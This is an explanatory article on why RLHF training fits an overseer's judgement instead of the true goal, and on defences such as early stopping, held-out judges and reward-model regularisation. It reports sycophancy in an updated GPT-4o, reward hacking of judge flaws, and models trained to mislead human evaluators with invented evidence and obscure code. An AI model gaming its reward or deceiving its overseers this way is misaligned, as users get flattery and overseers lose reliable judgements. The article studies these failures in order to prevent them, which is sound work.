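# Regularisation and distillation as defences against overfitting to an overseer's judgement

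## How training comes to fit the overseer instead of the goal

Developers usually finish training a language model by having a judge assess its answers and adjusting the model until the judgements improve. The judge may be a person, a second model that predicts what people would choose, or an AI system working from written instructions. Its verdicts stand in for what the developers care about, such as accuracy or honesty, and a model can learn to get good verdicts without becoming more accurate or honest. Most training methods meant to limit this are forms of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training signal too closely. Another method is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

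OpenAI ran into this problem publicly in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

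The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Nathan Lambert goes further in his course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, saying that the thumbs signal overpowered the others. His intuition is that training always moves whichever objective is easiest to move. He may be right, but OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its assessment an early one.

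The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline test sets, which cover things like maths, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees recall that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But some of the people whose job was to talk to the model and form an impression said that it felt slightly off. They had no measurements to support this, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI went by the users' response and released the update. That response was weaker evidence than it looked, because an A/B test collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward had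 just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings.

### One round of training

A model's *overseer* is whoever or whatever judges its behaviour during training. The *true target* is what those judgements ought to track. ChatGPT's overseer was partly a user reacting to a single answer, while the true target was longer-term. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

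People cannot rate every answer that a policy writes in training, so developers usually train a *reward model* to rate answers in their place. They have the policy write two answers to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many times. They then fit a network that gives each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts the person's choice. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person picks an answer that scores $d$ points higher than the other with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. This probability is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2.

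After that, training no longer needs the person. In each round, the policy gets a prompt and writes several answers, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The next round starts with a new prompt and the slightly changed policy. The reward model's score, which training pushes up, is called the *proxy score*. A *regulariser* is any change to this procedure that discourages solutions that fit the training signal too closely.

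### Where the gap comes from

The proxy score can diverge from the true target for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The overseer may be wrong, the reward model may have been trained on too few of the overseer's judgements, or the policy may have started to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

An overseer's *systematic error* is a mistake that it makes consistently. A preference for agreement is a well-documented example. Sharma and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found in existing human preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Mistakes that vary from rater to rater do much less harm, as a short proof in *BA-DPO* (2026) explains. The proof splits each rater's bias into a part that all raters share and a part specific to that rater.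 The shared part depends only on the prompt and the response, so the learned reward can include it like any real preference, whereas the individual part depends on who was rating, which the policy never observes, so no policy can reproduce it. Hiring more raters helps with individual biases but not with shared ones.

Automated overseers also have biases, some of them very odd. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, and the company traced this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers containing the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. The creature words also became more common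 outside that setting, where the reward had never applied.

A reward model trained on limited data makes errors that the overseer never made. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that human comparisons cover a very small part of all possible prompts and answers, and the reward model fills in the rest from whatever patterns its sample contains. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and compared the choices of learned preference models with those of people. The models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases, having magnified slight imbalances in their training data. Better data can correct this, and the proposed remedy is to add pairs in which the answer with the superficial feature loses.

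The remaining source of overfitting is the change in the policy during training. A reward model learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, but after enough rounds the policy writes kinds of answers that nobody compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward model's score for a response as the response's true value plus an error. The errors may be small on average over the comparison data. But training makes high-scoring responses more probable, including any that score high because their error is large and positive rather than because they are good.

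When a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Gathering new comparisons as the policy changes could address this, but it can also reinforce the reward model's errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how features that the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the new data, while features that it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, raters have little left with which to correct the reward model.

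In a 2023 talk that Lambert summarises, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman divided the sources of error differently, into approximation (the reward model cannot fit preferences perfectly), estimation (the reward model overfits its training set) and optimisation (the policy trains too hard against the reward model). The list is useful for debugging a reward model, but it leaves out flaws in the preferences themselves, which are a leading suspected cause in the GPT-4o case.

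### Why held-out data misses an overseer's error

The standard check for overfitting is to train on part of the data and see whether performance drops on the rest. This works in some cases but cannot work in others, as an invented example shows.

A rater compares 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The rater picks the right answer in all 750 pairs where the user has asked a plain question. In the other 250, the user has revealed a mistaken belief that the wrong answer agrees with, and the rater always picks the wrong answer. The developers hold back 200 pairs, 50 of which contain a mistaken belief.

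Suppose a reward model overfits. Answers with a semicolon happened to win most of their comparisons in the training pairs, so the model learned to score semicolons highly. It predicts 98% of the rater's choices in the training pairs but only 70% in the held-out pairs, which reveals the overfitting. A larger training sample fixes the problem, because semicolons win about half the time over enough comparisons.

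Now suppose that the developers do everything properly and the reward model learns the rater's actual rule, which is to prefer the right answer unless the user holds a mistaken belief, and in that case to prefer the answer that agrees with the user. The model predicts all of the rater's choices in both the training pairs and the held-back pairs, so it gets a perfect score on the usual check. When its choices are compared with an encyclopedia, however, it is right in 150 of the 200 held-back pairs, or 75%. Another thousand comparisons from the same rater would not correct these errors, because they would follow the same rule.

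Training then makes matters worse. Before any training on this reward, a policy might agree with a user's mistake in 10% of its answers. If we sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, we will keep an agreeing answer whenever there is one. The kept answer will then agree with the mistake 34% of the time with four samples and 81% of the time with sixteen. The increase comes entirely from more selection, since the rater is equally gullible in both cases.

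Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. When one keeps the best of $N$ answers, the rate of any behaviour changes by

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right),$$

where $g$ marks whether an answer shows the behaviour, $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than it, and the covariance runs over the starting policy's answers. In words, selection amplifies whatever is over-represented among the top scorers, and a larger $N$ puts more of the weight on the very top. If the starting policy never shows the behaviour, the covariance is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Real raters are less consistent than the invented one, but under weak optimisation a small bias is enough: sycophancy rises whenever agreeing answers have the higher average reward. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, such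 reward gaps were common, and they caused behaviour to drift in every configuration that the team tried.

Lambert makes the same distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while real quality falls. In his view, over-optimisation is a measurement problem, because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, on new data as well as old. This is also why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from a reward model's accuracy on data like its training data.

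A different judge can expose a systematic error. In experiments on *HH-RLHF*, a public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies against one harmlessness reward model and then re-scored their answers with another that training had never used. When the weight on harmlessness was high, the policies refused questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model favoured these refusals, while the held-out one marked them down. The two models did not conflict in this way on a second dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusal was the right response.

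A better judge is not always available. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers tasks on which human judgement itself is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about an AI system's safety. It argues that after training on human approval for these tasks, the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument is about where the field is heading and does not rest on an experiment of its own, but the same pattern already appears with the invented rater above, who approves of every error left in the selected answers.

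### What the defences try to do

Early stopping ends training before the proxy score diverges from the true target. To detect when that happens, developers need a *gold score*, a score from a better judge that isn't used in training.

Ensembles use several reward models instead of one. Models with different accidental errors will seldom all overrate the same bad answer, so a difference in their scores warns that the answer may be overrated. Models that learned from the same overseer will still share the overseer's mistakes.

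Dropout randomly removes parts of a network, or parts of the reward, at each training step, in the hope that the network cannot come to depend on a single exploitable part.

Drift penalties reduce the policy's reward as it moves away from a trusted earlier model. The common form is the KL penalty, which grows with the difference between the two models' probabilities and keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

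Distillation trains a fresh model on the outputs or preferences of another, in the hope of passing on the good behaviour without the exploits. Whether this works depends on what the outputs contain. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy setting.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human preferences, was an early advocate of staying close to something trusted. He was discussing the worry that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward loop described above, would find a "security vulnerability" in the overseer, meaning an input that makes it approve of a bad action. He suggested that one could keep the policy near an attempted imitation of the overseer, using a KL constraint to limit how far it drifts. A policy that does roughly what the overseer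 would have done has fewer chances to find something that fools the overseer.

His other option was a scheme called meeting halfway, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person and an AI system both attempt a task, and a second AI system guesses which of them made each attempt. The person tries to accomplish the task while passing for the first system, which tries only to pass for the person. Neither is rewarded for approval, so flattery doesn't help. The scheme limits the first system's ability, because it can learn only methods that are open to both of them. If the person can only walk and the system can only crawl, the system learns no way to move.

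Christiano thought these options were tricky but might help. His bigger concern was that developers have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway. Searching over many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to get things done, and he expected a competitive system would need to do it once deployed, even if its training had avoided it. The sixteen draws above are a search of this kind. His own plan for building stronger overseers, iterated amplification, also involves optimisation. A person works with the help of AI assistants, and developers then train a new model to reproduce the result.

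Another participant replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training process, since the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to test, while designers must choose the safeguards on training in advance. That seems right, though even a careful search ends at a bad answer if the ratings are bad. Christiano put most of his hope in "security amplification", an attempt to make the overseer harder to fool, for instance by breaking its judgements into small sub-tasks. Even combined with distillation, this would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. Developers would have to deal separately with those that the learning process introduces.

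## Measuring the gap and deciding when to stop

To test whether a defence against over-optimisation works, developers need a judge that training has not influenced. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not provide one.

Developers usually start with a judge that is better than the overseer at the task, such as an expert with plenty of time, a much larger reward model or a set of problems with known answers. During training, they save a copy of the policy (a *checkpoint*) at regular intervals and have every checkpoint answer the same held-back prompts. The better judge then gives each answer a gold score, and the overseer gives it a proxy score. Both averages usually rise at first. If the gold score then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, over-optimisation has begun. A good defence makes the gold score peak higher or fall more slowly, and lowering the proxy score alone does not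 count as an improvement.

Reward-model scores have no natural zero or unit, so the distance between the curves means little in itself. The direction of each curve is what matters.

Finding the better judge is the hard part. According to Lambert, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one, and used the other as the held-out judge. This is an easy way to catch mistakes that come from limited data, but it doesn't catch a preference for flattery that the raters shared. Testing on new prompts with the training judge is weaker still. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), which validated its policy this way, concedes that it has no independent measure of its judge's reliability.

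### When the better judge is also wrong

A gold score can be inaccurate and still identify the best checkpoint. Suppose the true quality of four successive checkpoints is 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, and the gold judge overrates each by 0.5. Its scores are then 1.5, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5, which still peak at the second checkpoint. The judge can even be badly wrong about individual answers, as long as its average error stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

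Now suppose that a confident tone sways the judge and the policy sounds more confident at each checkpoint, adding errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the gold scores. The scores become 1.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.6, and no longer show the decline. Conversely, if the judge dislikes long answers, the gold score will fall as the policy's answers grow longer, even if they are no worse.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures hacking as the rise in wrongly accepted answers since step 0. This excludes mistakes the judge made from the start, but not error that grows with training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which policies trained against AI judges that reason before deciding did well under a gold judge, partly through adversarial outputs that fooled it as well as the training judges.

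### The shape of the curves

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, kept the rest for validation, and optimised policies against the proxies.

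They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. For *best-of-$n$ selection*, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the team calculated the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

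$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method and each reward model. Here $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back.

With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b=2$, which corresponds to 4 nats or about 147 samples, with a gain of 1. Sixteen samples achieve a gain of 0.90. The gain shrinks to 0.66 at 60,000 samples and reaches zero at $d=4$, or about 24 million samples. The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance.

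Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure. It cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. But a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall of the gold score is better established than the exact curve.

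Larger proxies and more data both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved them, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar result, so a safe divergence limit for one method cannot be inferred from the other's.

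The team also distinguished two ways a proxy can fail. If its errors are well-behaved random noise, selection partly favours answers that the proxy overrates by chance, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. When quality and noise have equal variance, it rises half as fast. The team therefore attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the other kind of failure, which involves answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

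Gao and colleagues' appendix includes a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred by proxy score was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore also scores some answers oddly. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and this is the mismatch that matters most when the overseer makes systematic errors.

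Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. Their model treats the quality of answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that moves $K$ nats can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, which beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nothing in the data helps to find an answer better than the best of those. The gain is therefore at most

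$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. It follows that the budget $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score did grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990. Under either fit, the returns from extra data diminish quickly. The experiments used neither human labels nor a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the rule is a starting point for choosing a budget, not a replacement for a gold score.

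### People as the held-out judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison using human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure correctness, human approval and the training reward separately.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if the programs passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

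The team then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students with Python experience. The first group had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from each task without knowing whether each output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

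| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Laziness does not explain it either, because the evaluators spent about as much time or more on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training. After training, the models' invented evidence was more convincing and their faulty programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models improved and misled people much less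 often.

If a developer had used these evaluators as the gold judge, the gold score would have risen in all three cases. The two-judge procedure fails when the gold judge's error grows with training, as these evaluators' error did.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, however, raise a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the story at all. Under these conditions, a policy can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly. They reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes. The proxy score still rose, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept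 the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall.

Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They did not repeat the human study and reran only one of the three versions. They also found that roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task were truncated, but did not test how much this mattered.

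The critics seem to be right that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. The human results still have some value as evidence, because the evaluators had the passage and were fooled by policies trained against a reward that could not detect factual errors. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when the overseer cannot verify an answer.

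Later work with other measures had similar results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating above 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements) all became more frequent. In *RLHS* (2025), buyers rated an AI assistant, learned how their purchase had turned out, and then chose whether to keep or return it. Buyers were marginally more satisfied at first with the model trained on immediate feedback than with the one trained with hindsight. Return decisions make a better gold score than first impressions because they depend on the item as well as on how the assistant described it, but developers have to wait for them.

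### Stopping early

When a usable gold score is available, the simplest regulariser is to stop training at its peak. Developers check the gold score at intervals, continue for a fixed number of checks after the best one in case the drop was noise, and then return to the best checkpoint. This requires no change to the reward or the model, and it works equally well when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

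*Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a toy problem. Training uses a proxy reward of $1-e^{-\theta}$, where $\theta$ grows during training, while the true reward is $1-e^{-\theta}-c\theta$. The true reward peaks at $\theta=-\ln c$, where the gain from a little more training equals the harm. With $c=0.15$, the true reward is 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy rises from 0.847 to 0.969. A stopping rule based on noisy measurements of the true reward stopped training at step 9.2 on average, with a true reward of 0.560. A rule based on the proxy stopped at step 19.0, with a true reward of 0.547.

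The second rule did well only because this proxy levels off soon after the true peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept growing roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer waiting for it to level off would have trained far past the peak.

The gold score also has to be measured often enough. In simulated workloads, *EvalStop* (2026) saved 24% of the planned computation by checking after every 5% of training, and less than 1% by checking after every 30%. More checks create a smaller problem, because the highest of twenty noisy gold scores is probably due partly to luck. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts corrects for this.

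Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that one can stop in time without any gold score if one knows how wrong the proxy could be. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They studied small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent walks across, and represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The points of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in that space.

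Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90°, both rise. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it, in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each further face slows the proxy's rise and again risks lowering the true reward.

The stopping rule follows from the geometry. Let $\theta$ now be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below

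$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise, counting only directions in which policies can differ. If the angle could be 30°, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half that rate. If it is at most 10°, training can continue until the rate is down to about 17%.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the team's experiments, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But the rule has to guard against every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising, so it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the developer's angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no stopping at all. The most direct way to estimate the angle is to measure the true reward on some policies, which again requires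 a better judge. For language models, estimating the frequencies would also take a great deal of computation.

A detector of suspicious outputs is a more practical substitute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used one to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and got higher win rates than with a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged both which outputs won and which counted as hacking, so the result depends heavily on one judge.

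A stopping rule can only select a policy that the training run passed through. If the overseer is like the invented rater described earlier, the best checkpoint for users with mistaken beliefs is the one from before training.

### Testing the overseer directly

Developers would rather find an overseer's weaknesses before a long training run than infer them from falling performance during the run. Accuracy on labelled comparisons is the obvious test, but it is a poor guide. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently.

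Another test needs no correct labels. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewrites the rules that an AI judge applies. The verdicts should stay the same when the new wording means the same thing, and should become stricter or looser when the rules do. The share of verdicts that flip under equivalent wordings measures how unstable the judge is, but not how accurate it is, since a judge that is consistently wrong would pass this part of the test.

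A flaw in a judge may do no harm if the policy never finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tries to predict, before training, which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit. One of its judges accepted every maths answer that lacked the usual box around the result. One policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which the experimenters had not seeded with the behaviour, gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. This fits the result of Shapira and colleagues, since selection has almost nothing to amplify when a behaviour is this rare. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the overseer is sound, because a different policy might have found the flaw.

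*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* trains the policy to look for the overseer's flaws by adding a bonus to the overseer's reward when the overseer scores the policy higher than a flawless reference overseer would. The task is a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The policy gives a clue, and a program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hits a forbidden one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. The experimenters built overseers with known flaws. A "negligent" one ignored two of the four forbidden words, and a "biased" one underestimated how similar two of the forbidden words were to the clue.

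They also tried oversight with critiques, in which the policy names its target words and a second model points out forbidden words that the program would guess first. The overseer then only has to decide whether any objection is right.

| Oversight | Overseer's flaw | True score without bonus | True score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Direct scoring | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
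| Direct scoring | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent overseer scored directly, the bonus cut the true score by more than a third but lowered the overseer's own score only from 4.22 to 4.00. An ordinary run would have made this overseer look much safer than it was. Critiques almost eliminated the damage from negligence, because the second model found the words that the overseer would have skipped. They did not correct the bias, because a biased overseer also misjudges the critiques. With the bonus, the biased overseer's verdicts were right 65% of the time, compared with 91% for the negligent overseer.

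The test requires a reference overseer without the flaw, so developers can run it only on tasks where they already have a better judge. To rely on the same oversight for other tasks, they have to argue that the critiques can make up for the overseer's weaknesses on those tasks.

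## Building a reward model that is harder to exploit

Early stopping leaves the reward model as it is. If the model had fewer errors for the policy to find, the gold score could rise for longer and reach a higher peak. Most attempts to build such a reward model start from the standard loss for fitting the Bradley-Terry model to raters' choices,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

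where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the rater chose, $y_l$ is the answer that lost, $r_\theta$ is the score from a network with weights $\theta$, and $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. The network is usually a language model with one change. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a *reward head*, a small layer that turns the model's final *hidden state* (the list of numbers that represents the text) into a single score.

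### What the loss leaves open

The loss for a single comparison is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 0.018 when it leads by 4. The loss never reaches zero, and widening the gap always lowers it. If three raters in four would prefer the first answer, the correct gap is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. But most datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so a network that can memorise the pair keeps widening the gap past 1.1. If the verdict came from a rater in the minority, the network widens the gap in the wrong direction.

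Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the source of these inflated gaps. A score is the length of the reward head's weight vector, times the length of the hidden state, times the cosine of the angle between them. In their models, the head's length stayed close to 1. The hidden states of winning and losing answers, however, moved further and further apart, and a few pairs moved much further than the rest. The team believes that this uneven growth is what makes scores unreliable on new text. Their remedy is *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, which adds a penalty for every batch $B$ of comparisons:

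$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

If the scores in a batch average 3, the penalty is $9\lambda$, and if they average zero, there is no penalty.

The team trained reward models on 51,200 rows of data with answers from 17 language models, treating another reward model's judgements as the truth. They tested the reward models on familiar and new prompts, with answers from familiar and new language models, and the penalty improved on the baselines in all four combinations. The results on answers from new models matter most, because training gradually turns the policy into a new model. In another experiment, with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. A policy trained with the regularised reward model also gained 7% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a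 language model compares answers, while writing answers 40% shorter. The shorter answers are a good sign, because padding is a common way to exploit a reward model.

It is less clear why the penalty works. A pair with scores of +10 and −10 sums to zero, so the penalty does not reduce the gap between them, however large it is. It acts only when the scores in a batch drift up or down together. The hidden states became less spread out in the experiments, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

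The Bradley-Terry loss also stays the same if every answer to a prompt scores 10 points higher. This does little harm with one reward model, but it makes the scores of several reward models impossible to compare. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore penalised each pair separately, by $0.01\,(r_w+r_l)^2$, which keeps the midpoint of every pair near zero. This is stricter than the batch-wise version, where a pair that scores too high can offset one that scores too low. *BaseReward* (2025) tried a per-pair penalty with weights from 0 to 0.1 on a reward model that handles images and text, and left it out of the standard recipe.

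### Dropout inside the network

At each training step, dropout sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the surviving units by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps each unit's average value unchanged. Developers normally switch dropout off when the finished model scores answers.

Suppose the dropout rate is $p=0.2$ and two answers both score 4 without dropout. The first answer gets its whole score from one unit, so with dropout it scores 0 a fifth of the time and 5 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 2. The second answer gets 0.25 from each of sixteen units, and its standard deviation is 0.5. Random variation in the gap between two answers' scores raises the average Bradley-Terry loss, because the loss rises more when the gap shrinks than it falls when the gap widens by the same amount. Training therefore favours scores that draw on many units.

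Dropout can also estimate uncertainty if developers leave it on while the reward model scores answers. They pass the same answer through the network perhaps thirty times, each time with different units missing, and use the average as the score and the spread as the uncertainty. They can then subtract a multiple of the spread from the reward, so an answer with four times the spread of another loses four times as much. This technique, Monte Carlo dropout, dates from a 2016 paper by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists it among the ways to model uncertainty about rewards.

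Monte Carlo dropout works poorly when a network spreads a feature over many units, as networks often do. If several hundred units together represent "this answer agrees with the user", removing a fifth of them hardly changes the score, so the method gives a low uncertainty estimate.

There is little direct evidence that network dropout defends against over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.05 in their reward models for two tasks, and policies still exploited those models. So a little dropout is not enough, but we can't tell whether it helps, because they didn't train the same models without it. They also suspect that Monte Carlo dropout would miss the exploits they found, since it doesn't account for how far an answer lies from the training data.

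### Controlling what the hidden states keep

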